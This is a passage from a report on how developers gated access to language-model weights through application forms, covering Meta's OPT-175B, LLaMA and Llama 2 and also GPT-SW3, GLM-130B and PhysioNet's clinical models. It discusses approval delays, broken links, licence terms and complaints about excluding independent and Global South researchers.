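The simplest explanation is that Meta's reviewers collected applications and sent out the approvals in batches, about once a month after the first round. This is an inference from a few dozen posts, and Meta never described such a schedule. A fault on the download server could also produce a burst of complaints from everyone with a current link, but those people would have received their links on different days of the preceding week. The people who posted in May said theirs had arrived on almost the same day.

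Monthly batches would explain why some people waited for days and others for weeks. Someone who applied on 20 May might have had a link on 24 May, while an equally qualified colleague who applied on 26 May would have waited until late June. The approved applicant who wanted an extension in June recalled that approval had taken "several days". But batches do not explain the late-April complaints, which came while other people were receiving links, or the case of the person who seems to have posted in both April and June and must have missed the May round as well. Meta had presumably passed over or rejected some of these applications without telling anyone.

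### Links that did not work

Approved applicants could not always download the weights. On 19 April, a user had downloaded the two smaller models when the server began refusing every request, including those for files it had already delivered. The user wondered whether they had exceeded a traffic limit. Another user got the same error that day with a link received the day before.

The failures in late May are easier to judge because the users who reported them gave dates. The link from 25 May failed the next day. One link from 24 May had stopped working by 28 May and the other by 30 May, although Meta had promised seven days in the email. Commenters elsewhere told one of these users that links really expired within a day. An earlier user, who had accidentally deleted the tokenizer and could not download it again, guessed that each link worked only twice. Meta may have set a limit that it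 did not mention in the email, or the server may have been faulty, and outsiders could not tell which.

Some of the other failures were probably misunderstandings. On 21 June two users reported that they had clicked on the link in the email and got an error page. Clicking could not work, because the browser would send the asterisk to the server literally and no file has that name. The Los Alamos applicant, who wrote on 23 June, may have made the same mistake. The Japanese guide included a warning to copy the address and not click on it.

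Two users in China suspected that the server was blocking their country. One had entered their real details on the form and could not see why Meta would approve an application and then refuse the download.

People whose link had failed or expired had no clear way to get a new one. They could fill in the form again, but this seems to have put them back in the queue. The user who reapplied in June was still waiting a week later. Another user received a link on 21 June, found that one of the 13-billion-parameter model's files was much too small, and was asking for a new link on 14 July.

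A third party put the 7-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face. The page asked visitors to use the copy only if Meta had approved them through the form and they had then lost the files or had trouble converting them. This was a sensible service for approved researchers, but it relied on visitors to be honest about their approval, and Meta had introduced its review to avoid relying on people's honesty.

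### How many people Meta approved

Meta later gave a figure for LLaMA requests, but it does not seem ever to have published how many people or institutions it approved. It had earlier published at least one set of totals for OPT-175B.

In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg dated 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked how many researchers Meta had approved to receive the weights and what criteria it had used to select and vet them. They also asked what technical and administrative safeguards Meta had put in place to keep the model from spreading, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines.

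They requested answers by 15 June. No reply from Meta appears to be public. Posts on GitHub show that Meta approved at least a few dozen people. The true number must be far higher, since most successful applicants would have had no fault to report.

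## Other developers that reviewed applications by hand

Other developers besides Meta also made researchers apply for model weights. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, screened applicants for its GPT-SW3 models in 2023. Tsinghua University in Beijing required a request form for GLM-130B, which it released in August 2022. PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data, still restricts who can download language models trained on patient records. AI Sweden dropped its form within a year, while PhysioNet has kept its procedure, mainly because they were protecting against different risks.

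### GPT-SW3 and the Nordic trial period

GPT-SW3 is a family of models with 126 million to 40 billion parameters. AI Sweden built the models with the research institute RISE and WASP, a Swedish research programme, and trained them on more Swedish than any other language. Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues (*GPT-SW3*, 2023) write that the main goal was to give Nordic researchers full access to the weights of a model made for their own languages.

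AI Sweden's model card (2022) gives a release date of 20 December 2022, but applications seem to have opened the next month. On 23 January, Gillblad (2023) invited applications in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, and Lindholmen Science Park (2023), AI Sweden's host organisation, also dates the first invitations to January.

Gillblad worried that people could use the models to write hateful or misleading text, and that the models might contain sensitive information from their training data. But Gillblad thought that nobody would learn how to deal with these problems unless people tried the models on real tasks. AI Sweden therefore required applicants to promise that they would not use the models in harmful ways and would share what they learned with AI Sweden and the wider community.

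AI Sweden said in its call for applicants that everyone would have to accept a licence and be approved manually. It restricted the pre-release to organisations and individuals in the Nordic language-technology community, and gave them a Discord channel, workshops and a named member of staff to report to. Ekgren and colleagues add that applicants had to want the models for research. The licence, a modified version of the one BigScience had written for BLOOM, restricted what people could do with the models after they were approved.

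None of these texts mentions a publication record or a university email address. Individuals could apply, at least formally, and AI Sweden addressed its call to "developers and practitioners", which sounds broader than academic research. It did not explain how reviewers decided who belonged to the Nordic community, so a linguist in Germany who worked on Swedish might not have known whether they qualified.

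The regional limit made some sense as a precaution. Ekgren and colleagues compared their largest model with GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI that anyone could download. GPT-SW3 averaged 0.497 across 13 English tests and GPT-NeoX averaged 0.489, so a spammer writing in English gained little from GPT-SW3. GPT-SW3 was better at predicting Swedish text, scoring 1.92 to GPT-NeoX's 2.38 on a measure where lower is better. The more plausible misuser was someone abroad who wanted fluent Swedish or Danish propaganda, and under AI Sweden's rule that person would have had to pose as a local researcher to get the model.

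### What AI Sweden learned, and when it dropped the form

AI Sweden opened the GPT-SW3 models to everyone on 16 November 2023. In the announcement, *Open release of GPT-SW3*, Sahlgren (2023) wrote that staff had manually granted researchers in the Nordic region access, and that the researchers' feedback made an open release "the natural next step". Ekgren and colleagues reported that the restricted phase had revealed no significant flaws or adversarial effects.

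The finding of "no significant flaws" is weaker than it sounds, because AI Sweden does not seem to have published how many people applied, how many it approved or what they tested. The finding means much less if a dozen people tried the model than if several hundred did. The testers had also passed a manual check and promised not to cause harm. They could find ordinary faults, such as poor Norwegian or offensive answers to innocent questions, but their good behaviour is little evidence of what unvetted people would do with the weights. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 had a similar limitation.

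AI Sweden learned about demand from a separate validation project, in which organisations from different parts of society tried the models on practical tasks. Ekgren and colleagues found a "tangible need" for models that users could modify, fine-tune and run on their own machines. This supports releasing weights rather than offering an API. It also weakens the case for limiting them to researchers, because an organisation like Region Halland wants a working service more than a research project. When AI Sweden announced the open release, it pointed to this regional authority, which was exploring whether language models could summarise medical records.

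The length of the trial is uncertain. Ekgren and colleagues say it lasted about six months, but Gillblad's invitation and the open release are almost ten months apart. The team may have collected what it needed by the summer and then spent time preparing the release, which also included new versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

AI Sweden has since ended its application procedure for GPT-SW3. On the *GPT-SW3* page where people used to apply, the question "Do you want access to GPT-SW3?" now leads to the download on Hugging Face. Meta never made it as clear to applicants for OPT-175B or the first LLaMA whether their application procedures had ended.

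Sources differ on how freely people can use the weights under the new licence. Ekgren and colleagues describe it as a slightly modified version of Apache 2, a common open-source licence, which would allow nearly any use. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on their openness, lists one GPT-SW3 model under a modified responsible-AI licence, a type that prohibits particular uses. AI Sweden may have used different terms for different versions. According to both sources, users no longer have to apply for the weights.

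### GLM-130B and its request form

Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group trained GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters, on servers that the start-up Zhipu.AI paid for. In its launch post, the group wrote that OpenAI's GPT-3 was unavailable to most people in the world, and that it wanted a model that "anyone, anywhere can download". The group described the weights as publicly available on GitHub.

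The GitHub page for zai-org's *GLM-130B* has a "Download Model" button, which opened a Google form, according to a copy of the page's source held by Ecosyste.ms. In a thread started by LucienShui, *请问有未量化的版本吗?* ("Is there an unquantised version?"), a Hugging Face user advised applying through the official GitHub repository and waiting for a time-limited link to download about 260 gigabytes of files.

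This resembles Meta's procedure for LLaMA, but the Tsinghua team does not seem to have described who could apply, how it judged requests or how long an answer took. A time-limited link can come from a staff member who has read the application or from a script that answers every form. GLM-130B had an application form, but nothing public confirms that anyone screened applications by hand.

*The GLM-130B License*, from the GLM-130B Model Team, allows non-commercial research and forbids commercial, military and illegal use. Users must also not do anything that may undermine China's "national security and national unity", and any dispute goes to a court in Beijing. A foreign researcher studying Chinese censorship might have hesitated to agree to those terms. But the licence applies worldwide and, unlike Meta's licences, does not exclude people in countries under US embargo.

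The team reported download requests from more than 1,000 research institutions in 60 countries between August 2022 and March 2023 (Dong 2023, in the lecture slides *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试*). Tang, the project's leader, also counts more than 1,000 institutions in the slides *ChatGLM*, but in 69 countries. To count institutions, the team needed to know where applicants worked, so presumably the form asked for an affiliation or the team inferred one from email addresses.

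Dong's list includes requests from Stanford, Cambridge and Peking University, as well as Google, Huawei, the carmaker XPeng and China Construction Bank. Dong does not say how many requests the team approved, and the bank's entry may mean only that one of its employees filled in the form. Still, the list suggests that companies were at least as interested in GLM-130B as in LLaMA, even though GLM-130B's licence stopped them from using it in products.

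The team never explained why it wanted a form. One obvious reason is to enforce the non-commercial licence, and another is to track who had the weights. The form also produced evidence of demand, which was useful because the team had struggled to pay for training and was still looking for sponsors when it released the model. Dong and Tang both used the count of institutions to show the model's reach. If the form was mainly for counting users, the team would have had little reason to reject anyone.

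The technical paper *GLM-130B* (2022) calls its model "open-sourced" and contrasts it with closed models such as GPT-3. Other researchers also used the word loosely. Ekgren and colleagues marked GLM-130B, OPT-175B and LLaMA as open in a table of large models because people could download the weights, without distinguishing models that required an application form from those that did not. Surveys that use this definition will overstate how easily researchers could get models in 2022 and 2023.

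The group does not appear to have formally withdrawn the form, and Ecosyste.ms's copy still linked to it in March 2025. By then the developers had long offered their smaller models as ordinary open downloads. They released ChatGLM-6B, a chatbot with about 6 billion parameters, on 14 March 2023, and Dong reported two million downloads from Hugging Face by late May. One user or automated system can download a model many times, but the gap between that figure and GLM-130B's 1,000 institutions in about seven months is large enough to show that most users went to the open model. The form explains only part of the difference, because ChatGLM-6B also needed only 6 gigabytes of graphics memory in its most compressed form, while GLM-130B needed at least four high-end graphics cards.

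### Models trained on patient records

Two days after Gillblad invited applications for GPT-SW3, Lehman and Johnson (2023, *Clinical-T5*) released four language models through PhysioNet. The largest has 770 million parameters, far fewer than some of the OPT models that Meta let anyone download. Lehman and Johnson restricted access because they had trained the models on doctors' and nurses' notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records that PhysioNet distributes to approved researchers.

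A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them. Lehman and Johnson cite an earlier experiment in which the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 memorised sensitive information, while smaller versions leaked less. The MIMIC notes have tags in place of patients' names, so a leaked passage would not normally name anyone. But somebody who knew a patient might recognise them from a rare illness combined with an unusual accident. Lehman and Johnson do not report a test of how much Clinical-T5 leaks, so they were guarding against a risk they inferred from other models.

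To download the weights, a researcher must:

1. become a credentialed user of PhysioNet;
2. complete a course on research with human data and submit proof of it;
3. sign the data use agreement for the project.

The first two steps concern the researcher, so anyone who has already completed them for the MIMIC notes has little left to do. Many people who want a model of hospital language have probably done so. PhysioNet also ties the download to an account. The instructions in *Clinical-T5 Models*, a Hugging Face page, require a PhysioNet username and password, whereas anyone with a current LLaMA download link could use it.

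Unlike Meta's applicants, these applicants can see the requirements before they start. Newcomers must first get credentials from PhysioNet, but the model's page does not say who there decides on them or how long the decision takes.

Once a credentialed user has the files, PhysioNet has no more technical control over them than Meta had over LLaMA. Lehman and Johnson tell users not to pass the models to anyone without credentials, and the signed agreement gives that instruction some force. A researcher who breaks the agreement risks losing access to the patient data their work depends on, which is probably a better deterrent than losing the right to use one language model.

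### Why vetting lasted at PhysioNet

The Me-LLaMA medical models, which Xie, Chen and colleagues released on 5 June 2024 (*Me-LLaMA*, 2024), show most clearly what PhysioNet's procedure is for. The team started from Llama 2, which by then almost anyone could get from Meta within hours, and trained it further on 129 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only a twentieth of this text was hospital notes, and the rest was biomedical literature and general writing. The notes were still enough to put the finished models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, behind credentialed access. Xie and colleagues say the models fall under the same ethics approval and rules as the MIMIC data. Users must also follow Meta's community licence, so these models have two sets of conditions and are harder to get than Llama 2.

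Developers who train on MIMIC have much less discretion over how they release weights than Meta or AI Sweden had. They signed an agreement to get the notes, and *Clinical-T5 Models* explains that releasing a model that leaks them would violate it. These developers could not simply put the weights on an open website if checking applicants became too much work. They also don't have to check applicants themselves, because PhysioNet already has a procedure for checking people who request the underlying data.

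The reason for vetting also lasts longer for a model trained on patient notes. The University of Washington team opened Grover once other groups had released similar models, and AI Sweden opened GPT-SW3 after a trial without serious problems. But a better medical model from another laboratory would not make the patient notes in MIMIC any less private, and a year without a reported leak would not remove them from the weights. In 2026 PhysioNet still listed Me-LLaMA under credentialed access and required an approved account for restricted data.

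Meta's screening of applicants for OPT-175B was more like AI Sweden's than PhysioNet's, because Meta was worried about what people might do with the model. But Meta did not set a trial period or ask recipients to report back, so it had no obvious point at which to decide that screening was no longer needed.

| Model | Purpose of the procedure | Reviewer | What applicants needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
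| GPT-SW3 | Find faults and limit misuse before an open release | AI Sweden staff | A place in the Nordic language-technology community, a research purpose, and promises to avoid harm and share findings | Open to everyone from 16 November 2023 |
| GLM-130B | Never explained | Unknown; manual review unconfirmed | A completed form and acceptance of a non-commercial licence | Form still linked in March 2025 |
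| Clinical-T5 and Me-LLaMA | Protect patients whose notes are in the training data | PhysioNet | Credentialed status, training and a signed data use agreement | Still restricted in 2026 |

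## Complaints from independent researchers and the Global South

People began complaining on GitHub about LLaMA's form within hours of the announcement on 24 February 2023, several days before Meta seems to have approved anyone. They argued that the rules shut out hobbyists, independent researchers and people in countries without large institutions. In March, others complained of unexplained refusals, and two users in China suspected that the server was blocking their downloads.

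### Three objections to the rules

The broadest complaint is GitHub issue 13, from 25 February. Its writer pointed out that Meta claimed to be democratising AI while giving the model only to "elite institutions". This excluded independent researchers, "non aligned scientists" and "people from countries without big institutions". The writer wanted Meta to let any individual download the model, for a small fee to cover the bandwidth if necessary.

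The writer argued that outsiders make the big breakthroughs, citing Einstein, who worked in a patent office, and Newton, who supposedly worked outside the official academy. These are not very good examples, because Newton was a Cambridge professor at 26 and Einstein had published several physics papers before the famous ones of 1905. EleutherAI, which started as a group of volunteers on a chat server, would have been a better choice. Meta's researchers had listed its 20-billion-parameter model among the few large ones that anybody could download.

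Meta and the writer of issue 13 also meant different things by "democratising". In its launch post, Meta (2023) wrote that smaller models would help researchers who "don't have access to large amounts of infrastructure", so it meant lowering the cost of hardware, which LLaMA did by a lot. The writer was concerned with permission, and LLaMA was more restrictive than OPT in this respect because Meta required the form for all four sizes.

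Issue 5, opened on launch day, is about that step back. Its writer belonged to a community of hobbyists who used language models to write novels, play text adventures and chat with invented characters. With OPT, they could download models of up to 66 billion parameters. The writer argued that some of the LLaMA models would presumably be no better than that, so releasing them would not help anyone who wanted to produce misinformation, since such a person could already rent a cloud machine and run a larger model. Hobbyists would gain much more, because they needed the best model that would fit on a home computer. The community had found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters got a person's gender wrong more often than one with 6 billion, and that such mistakes became steadily rarer from 13 billion upwards.

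The writer therefore asked Meta to release at least the LLaMA models that were no more coherent than the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. The writer also asked for a licence that allowed commercial use for fiction, because the pay-per-use services that many hobbyists relied on could not rent out a model licensed only for non-commercial use.

This argument is more careful than the one in issue 13, and close to the marginal-risk test that the NTIA recommended in 2024. But it would not have justified the open release of much of LLaMA. Meta's developers reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and GPT-3 was more than twice the size of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model. By the writer's own standard, probably only the 7-billion-parameter model could have qualified for open release, though that was the model a hobbyist was most likely to be able to run.

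Issue 15, also from 25 February, objected to the form itself and called the release a "sneaky advertisement" to get researchers to send Meta their data. Applicants had to describe themselves and their projects, and someone at Meta would decide whether they got "limited access". The issue supposed that having a Facebook account and blogging about Meta's openness would help, but there is no evidence for that. Meta AI had apparently promised on the form to use the answers only to assess eligibility, without saying how long it would keep them.

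The form also ran on Google's servers, and on 24 March another GitHub user reported that their privacy software had stopped it from displaying properly. Disclosing personal details was probably harmless for most applicants, but those with unpublished ideas had a better reason to hesitate, because Meta employed researchers in the same field.

### How each condition excludes people

Meta does not seem to have published its selection criteria for LLaMA. The best guide is Meta AI's earlier disclosure that priority for access to OPT-175B depended on publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan.

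The email condition excludes independent researchers almost by definition. It also excludes some people with institutional posts. A lecturer may use Gmail for everything because the university's mail server is unreliable, and a small charity may have no web domain. Such applicants belonged to groups that Meta had invited to apply, but they would have looked unaffiliated to a reviewer.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) lists obstacles to publishing for researchers in the Global South, including journals that charge authors, weaker funding, fewer highly ranked local journals, language barriers and less access to international networks. Meta did not ask for publications in prestigious journals, so a paper in a Brazilian or Indonesian journal should have counted, but a reviewer who could not read it may have given it less weight. Many independent researchers are known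 for software, datasets or fine-tuned models rather than papers, and Meta did not explain whether a link to a code repository qualified as a publication.

A detailed proposal is the only one of the three that an outsider can produce without help. Meta's announcements were in English, and applicants presumably had to write in English too. That is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, since researchers in this field already read and write papers in English. By the time of LLaMA, applicants could also get ChatGPT to write the proposal, which made a long proposal less useful to reviewers as a sign of effort. On 27 February, one GitHub user posted an open letter, written by ChatGPT, asking Meta to release the weights.

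The conditions overlap a good deal, because a university post comes with a university email address, a reason to publish and practice at writing proposals. Applicants without a post will often fail two conditions at once, and even an excellent proposal may not make up for this.

### A worked example

A hypothetical applicant for OPT-175B in June 2022 is a software engineer at a bank in Nairobi who has spent two years adapting small language models to Swahili. She has put her code and models online but has never written a paper, and she applies from a Gmail address. Her proposal explains in detail how she would measure toxic output in Swahili and what hardware she would use. A second applicant, also hypothetical, is a professor at a large university who has a long list of publications and writes two sentences about the project.

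| Condition for priority | Engineer | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Links to earlier publications | No | Yes |
| Email at an academic institution or industry research laboratory | No | Yes |
| Extensive details of the intended research | Yes | No |

On a strict reading, an applicant must meet all three conditions, so neither the professor nor the engineer gets priority. If reviewers instead counted how many conditions each person met, the professor would come first, with two to the engineer's one. The engineer would come first only if a good proposal outweighed the other two conditions together, and Meta published nothing to suggest that it did.

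She may not have been eligible, because she works for a bank, which is not an industry research laboratory, a university, a government or a civil society organisation. She could have joined a volunteer research group and applied as a member of civil society, but the group's email address would not have met the condition either.

If Meta did accept her form, she might have had to wait until about November 2023, given how slowly it was working through the queue. By then Llama 2 had been available to almost everyone for four months.

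The delay would not have harmed her much in this case. She could download the 66-billion-parameter OPT model without applying, and from July 2022 she could also use BLOOM, which BigScience had trained on some Swahili. She probably could not have afforded the hardware for OPT-175B anyway. The same conditions did more harm to outsiders once the models were small enough for them to run. LLaMA's smallest model ran on a single graphics processor, so she could have used it, but Meta offered no open version.

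### Refusals and silence

In March 2023, the games-industry news site 80 Level reported in *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* that many people, including industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts, had commented that Meta declined their applications "for seemingly no reason". The report does not name any of them or quote a rejection.

LLaMA was only about a week old at the time, and the first approvals seem to have gone out on the evening of 1 March, so people who had applied and heard nothing could easily have described themselves as declined. Applicants on GitHub in the same weeks complained of waiting, and none mentioned a rejection. Meta may still have quickly refused some people who plainly fitted none of its categories, since such refusals take less checking than approvals.

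Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, told The Verge on 6 March that Meta was sharing LLaMA with "select, hand-picked research engineers and groups". Presser did not mention having applied, so this is evidence of how the procedure looked from outside, not how Meta treated independent applicants.

Some applicants received no reply even though the rules did not exclude them. Without a stated reason for refusal, they could not try to fix the problem, for example by asking a colleague with a university address to apply. The lack of a reply was also harder on scrupulous people than on others. On 12 April a GitHub user asked whether researchers without approval could use the leaked copy of LLaMA. The user wrote that people with bad intentions already had it, while researchers were stuck in a "gray zone".

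Researchers have made the same complaint about other companies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write that admission to companies' researcher access programmes can depend on knowing people there. At OpenAI, for example, they had a strong impression that contact with employees helped. Researchers without connections may get no reply, or a refusal with no reason, because companies have no obligation to answer. Longpre and colleagues suspect that backlogs are partly to blame, since companies assign few people to read applications.

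These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, most of them at well-known American universities. They concern access to companies' running systems more than downloads. The backlog explanation fits what LLaMA applicants described, but nobody seems to have shown that knowing someone at Meta helped.

There is better evidence that people consider affiliation when they have discretion over requests. AlDahoul and colleagues report a field experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who emailed academics asking for research materials. Signals of the sender's race significantly affected responses to requests for paywalled articles, while the sender's institution played a larger role in responses to requests for datasets. A request for model weights is more like a request for a dataset, because the recipient could misuse the file and the owner cannot get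 it back. But staff following a company's rules may behave differently from academics answering their own email.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran a similar test on five language models, each playing a professor. In a pilot, every model approved every request, regardless of the requester's country. Preferences appeared only when the model had to choose between two people. The three large models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tended to choose the person from the Global South, especially if that person's country was poor. Two small models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, tended to choose the person from the Global North.

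This is not evidence about Meta's human reviewers in 2022 and 2023, but the difference between the pilot and the main experiment is relevant to any queue. Ranking applicants matters only when there is not enough for everyone. Meta could easily copy the weights but had limited reviewer time, so a few more reviewers would have greatly helped applicants at the bottom of the ranking, even under the same criteria.

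Unexplained refusals continued after manual screening ended. In *Access request rejected for meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, hugepofs, a self-taught programmer in Arkansas who had applied for Llama 2 as an independent developer, described one. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face model pages, counts 85 discussions about permission to access a model, more than on any other access or licensing topic. It does not report where those users lived.

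### Blocked downloads in China

Users whom Meta had already approved could still be blocked because of their location. On 2 March 2023, a user in China had downloaded the three smaller LLaMA models and more than half of the largest when the remaining files failed (issue 57). The next day the server refused the connection, and the user suggested that Meta might be blocking mainland China. A week later, another user in China reported that Meta had approved their application but that the server had denied access (issue 164). They tried a VPN, got another error, and asked whether any licence or notice listed the countries that could not download the model.

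In both cases, the links had probably expired or reached a limit that Meta had not mentioned. Neither case looks much like a nationwide block. Such a block would have stopped the first user at the first file, but that user had already received most of the weights. A VPN should have got the second user around a block, unless the server also refused VPN companies' addresses. Applicants elsewhere met similar refusals, including one at Johns Hopkins University in May. Meta's reviewers had also approved the second user, who had openly applied from China.

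Meta's research licence for LLaMA barred anyone in a "comprehensively sanctioned jurisdiction" from downloading or using the model, without naming any countries. In early 2023 the United States had comprehensive sanctions on Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and some Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine, but not on China. A doctoral student in Tehran or Havana therefore could not lawfully use LLaMA, whatever their publications or email address. Meta had little choice, since it has to obey US sanctions law.

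The licence also excluded anyone on a government list of restricted parties. The US government had put several Chinese universities on such a list, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, so a researcher at one of them could hardly have accepted the terms on its behalf.

Chinese applicants had a further problem because China blocks Google, and people there usually need a VPN to open a Google form. Meta's licence forbids users to disguise their location through "IP proxying", so a careful applicant could have concluded that using a VPN to reach the form would break the model's terms. Researchers seem to have managed anyway, and the Tsinghua team itself used a Google form for GLM-130B.

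### How much evidence there is from the Global South

There is very little direct testimony from the Global South. No named researcher in Africa, Latin America or South Asia seems to have published an account of applying for OPT-175B or LLaMA and failing to get it. In the LLaMA tracker from February to June 2023, only two people who complained about access appear to have given their country, and both were in China. The applicant from Nanjing University who got no answer about OPT-175B brings the total to three cases, all from China, whose leading universities have far more money than most in the Global South. Issue 13 raised the problem of countries without big institutions, but its writer did not say where they lived.

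The lack of testimony does not show that few people were excluded. Some may never have applied because their group was not on the list of eligible ones. Others may have got no reply and not known that applicants were discussing the form on GitHub, in English. But demand may also have been low. On 4 April a GitHub user listed the 20 languages that LLaMA supported, all of them European, and asked about Persian. Many people in the Global South work in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, but a researcher who wanted a model for Amharic or Tamil had less reason to fill in the form.

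Meta published neither a breakdown by country nor its refusals, so its numbers do not settle the question either. The 49 countries where it had approved applicants for OPT-175B do allow a rough minimum estimate for the Global South. AlDahoul and colleagues used a published classification to place 32 countries in the Global North and 80 in the Global South. If those 32 make up the entire Global North, at least 17 of Meta's 49 countries were in the Global South. But those 17 countries may have had only one recipient each, which together would be about 2.5% of the 668 entities that Meta approved.

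The real share could be much higher, but it would still be hard to interpret. The same classification puts Singapore, Qatar and Romania in the Global South, and complaints of exclusion are not usually about researchers there. Showing that the screening itself was biased would require the number of applications from each country as well as the number of approvals. For example, a region that submitted 2% of the applications and received 2.5% of the approvals would have done slightly better than average.

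The complaint about independent researchers is on firmer ground. It needs no statistics, because Meta's published list of eligible groups left them out.

### Meta's answers

Meta does not seem to have published a direct reply to these complaints. In its defence, it could point out that it held back only the largest OPT model, as The Decoder reported in *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date*. This is a good defence of the 2022 release, but not of the LLaMA release, where issue 5 asked Meta to hold back only the largest model again.

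Eligibility was also worldwide. In its OPT-175B announcement, Meta AI invited industry research laboratories "around the world", and apart from sanctions it excluded no country. The complaint in issue 13, which did not dispute this, was that some countries have few institutions of the kinds Meta listed, so people there have fewer ways to qualify even if Meta treats every institution alike.

Meta later set up the *Open Innovation AI Research Community*, a programme of workshops and joint research that began with a meeting in London in November 2023. It accepts professors at accredited universities anywhere in the world, including several from the same university, and encourages applications from institutions in the Global South and from those that serve underrepresented students. This is an improvement for a professor in Dhaka or Accra, but the three meetings on the programme's published timeline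 took place in London and New York, and travel there is expensive and often requires a visa.

The community is narrower for independent researchers than the forms were. It is for professors only, whereas the LLaMA form was open to government staff, charities and industry laboratories, and a doctoral student could apply as an academic. The community also never provided access to weights, which professors could download under the Llama 2 licence by November 2023.

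The terms of this programme give some support to two of the suspicions raised on GitHub. The writer of issue 13 suspected Meta of wanting outside researchers' ideas for free, and Meta describes the community as a source of feedback that can support its future models. Applicants also agree to receive information from Meta, which is roughly what the writer of issue 15 expected of the LLaMA form. Neither term is unusual for a corporate research programme, and applicants can read both before they apply.

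Later research suggests that access remains unequal. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) lists fair access for a diverse range of researchers and institutions as an unresolved question for access programmes, and warns that these programmes could entrench existing inequalities. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers in the Global South and at poorer universities often depend on the free versions of commercial systems, which providers can slow down or withdraw at any time.

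Most of the formal programmes are outside the Global South. *After the Award* (2026) covers ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or computing power. Judging by their names, OpenAI and Anthropic run six of them, and universities or public bodies in the United States and Canada run the other four. The selection may partly reflect where its researchers looked. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which compares companies' programmes, also found none documented at Cassava Technologies, an African technology company. None of the programmes in that comparison renews automatically, so researchers have to reapply after one project or a fixed amount of credit.

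## Llama 2 and the move to near-automatic approval

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and made it available to many people who had been ineligible for LLaMA. On the model's GitHub page, Meta offered it to "individuals, creators, researchers, and businesses of all sizes". Applicants still had to fill in a form, but most seem to have received a download link within minutes or hours. Anyone who wanted the copy on Hugging Face had to make a second request there, and some waited weeks for an answer.

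### The form on Meta's website

Applicants entered their name, email address, country and organisation on Meta's website instead of in a Google form. They selected the models they wanted, ticked a box accepting the terms and clicked "Accept and Continue". Meta emailed approved applicants a link to paste into a download program, as it had for LLaMA.

The new link lasted 24 hours, whereas a LLaMA link was supposed to last seven days. The six models came in three sizes, with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, and each size had a plain version and a "chat" version trained for conversation. The full set was about 350 gigabytes, based on file sizes that users reported. Downloading it in a day required an average speed of about 33 megabits per second, roughly ten times the speed needed to download the full LLaMA set in seven days. Some links failed early, and one user guessed that Meta limited the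 number of files per link.

An expired link was much less of a problem than before, because people could usually get another by filling in the form again. One user had already tried six links by the day after the release.

As with LLaMA, anyone could use a link meant for someone else. On 20 July a GitHub user asked, in Chinese, to borrow a link, and on 30 July another user pasted a complete one into the title of a public post. The address encodes an expiry time of 07:43 UTC the next day, so others had almost 24 hours to use it. Such sharing would have defeated the screening for LLaMA, but few people needed to borrow a Llama 2 link because they could usually get their own.

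### What Meta stopped asking for

The clearest comparison is with OPT-175B, the only model for which Meta published its conditions for priority.

| | OPT-175B (2022) | Llama 2 (from July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier publications | Needed for priority | Not requested |
| Research plan | Extensive details needed for priority | Not requested |
| Organisation | Email address had to match a university or industry laboratory for priority | Applicants named one, with no known preference for any type |
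| Country | Licence excluded embargoed countries | Applicants named one, and Meta blocked some regions |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | Mostly allowed |

People with no research background got Llama 2. In September 2023, a self-described beginner wrote that they had the original weights "officially from meta" and wanted simple instructions to make the model reply "Hello World". In December, an application engineer who was "not much into data science" was trying to run the smallest model on a home graphics card. Neither would obviously have had priority under the 2022 conditions.

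A user's country still affected access. On 25 August a user who did not give their location tried to download the model and got the message "Sorry, the download is not available in your region." This message gave a reason, whereas two approved LLaMA applicants in China had received errors with no explanation.

Meta put its conditions on use into the licence and did not ask applicants how they planned to use the model. The *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* prohibits using the model for military purposes, malware, fraud, disinformation or a long list of other harmful activities. It also prohibits using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Users must delete their copies if the agreement ends, which the research licence for the first LLaMA had not required.

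The only requests Meta still promised to judge individually were those from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. These companies, a handful of the world's largest technology firms, had to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". In 2022, Meta had used its discretion on requests from students and university laboratories.

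The community licence also settled an ambiguity in the earlier ones. It lets users distribute the weights as long as they include a copy of the agreement, and it binds anyone who uses the model, whether or not they have clicked "I Accept". Someone Meta had refused could therefore get a copy from another user, apparently without breaking the licence, unless trade law or the use policy prohibited it. Such copies were easy to find. By December 2023, people on GitHub were discussing compressed versions of Llama 2 that a user called TheBloke had uploaded to Hugging Face.

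### The second request on Hugging Face

Meta also published Llama 2 on Hugging Face, in a format that works with Transformers, the site's widely used software library. The files from Meta's own link did not work with Transformers until users converted them. One user whose server had no internet connection wrote in November 2023 that they had been stuck on this for about two weeks. The Hugging Face copy was more convenient for many people, but the approval they already had from Meta did not give them access to it.

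*Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face*, Meta's introduction to the second form, required applicants to get approval on Meta's website first. Their Hugging Face account had to use the email address they had given Meta, "or your request will not be approved". Meta promised to process requests in one to two days.

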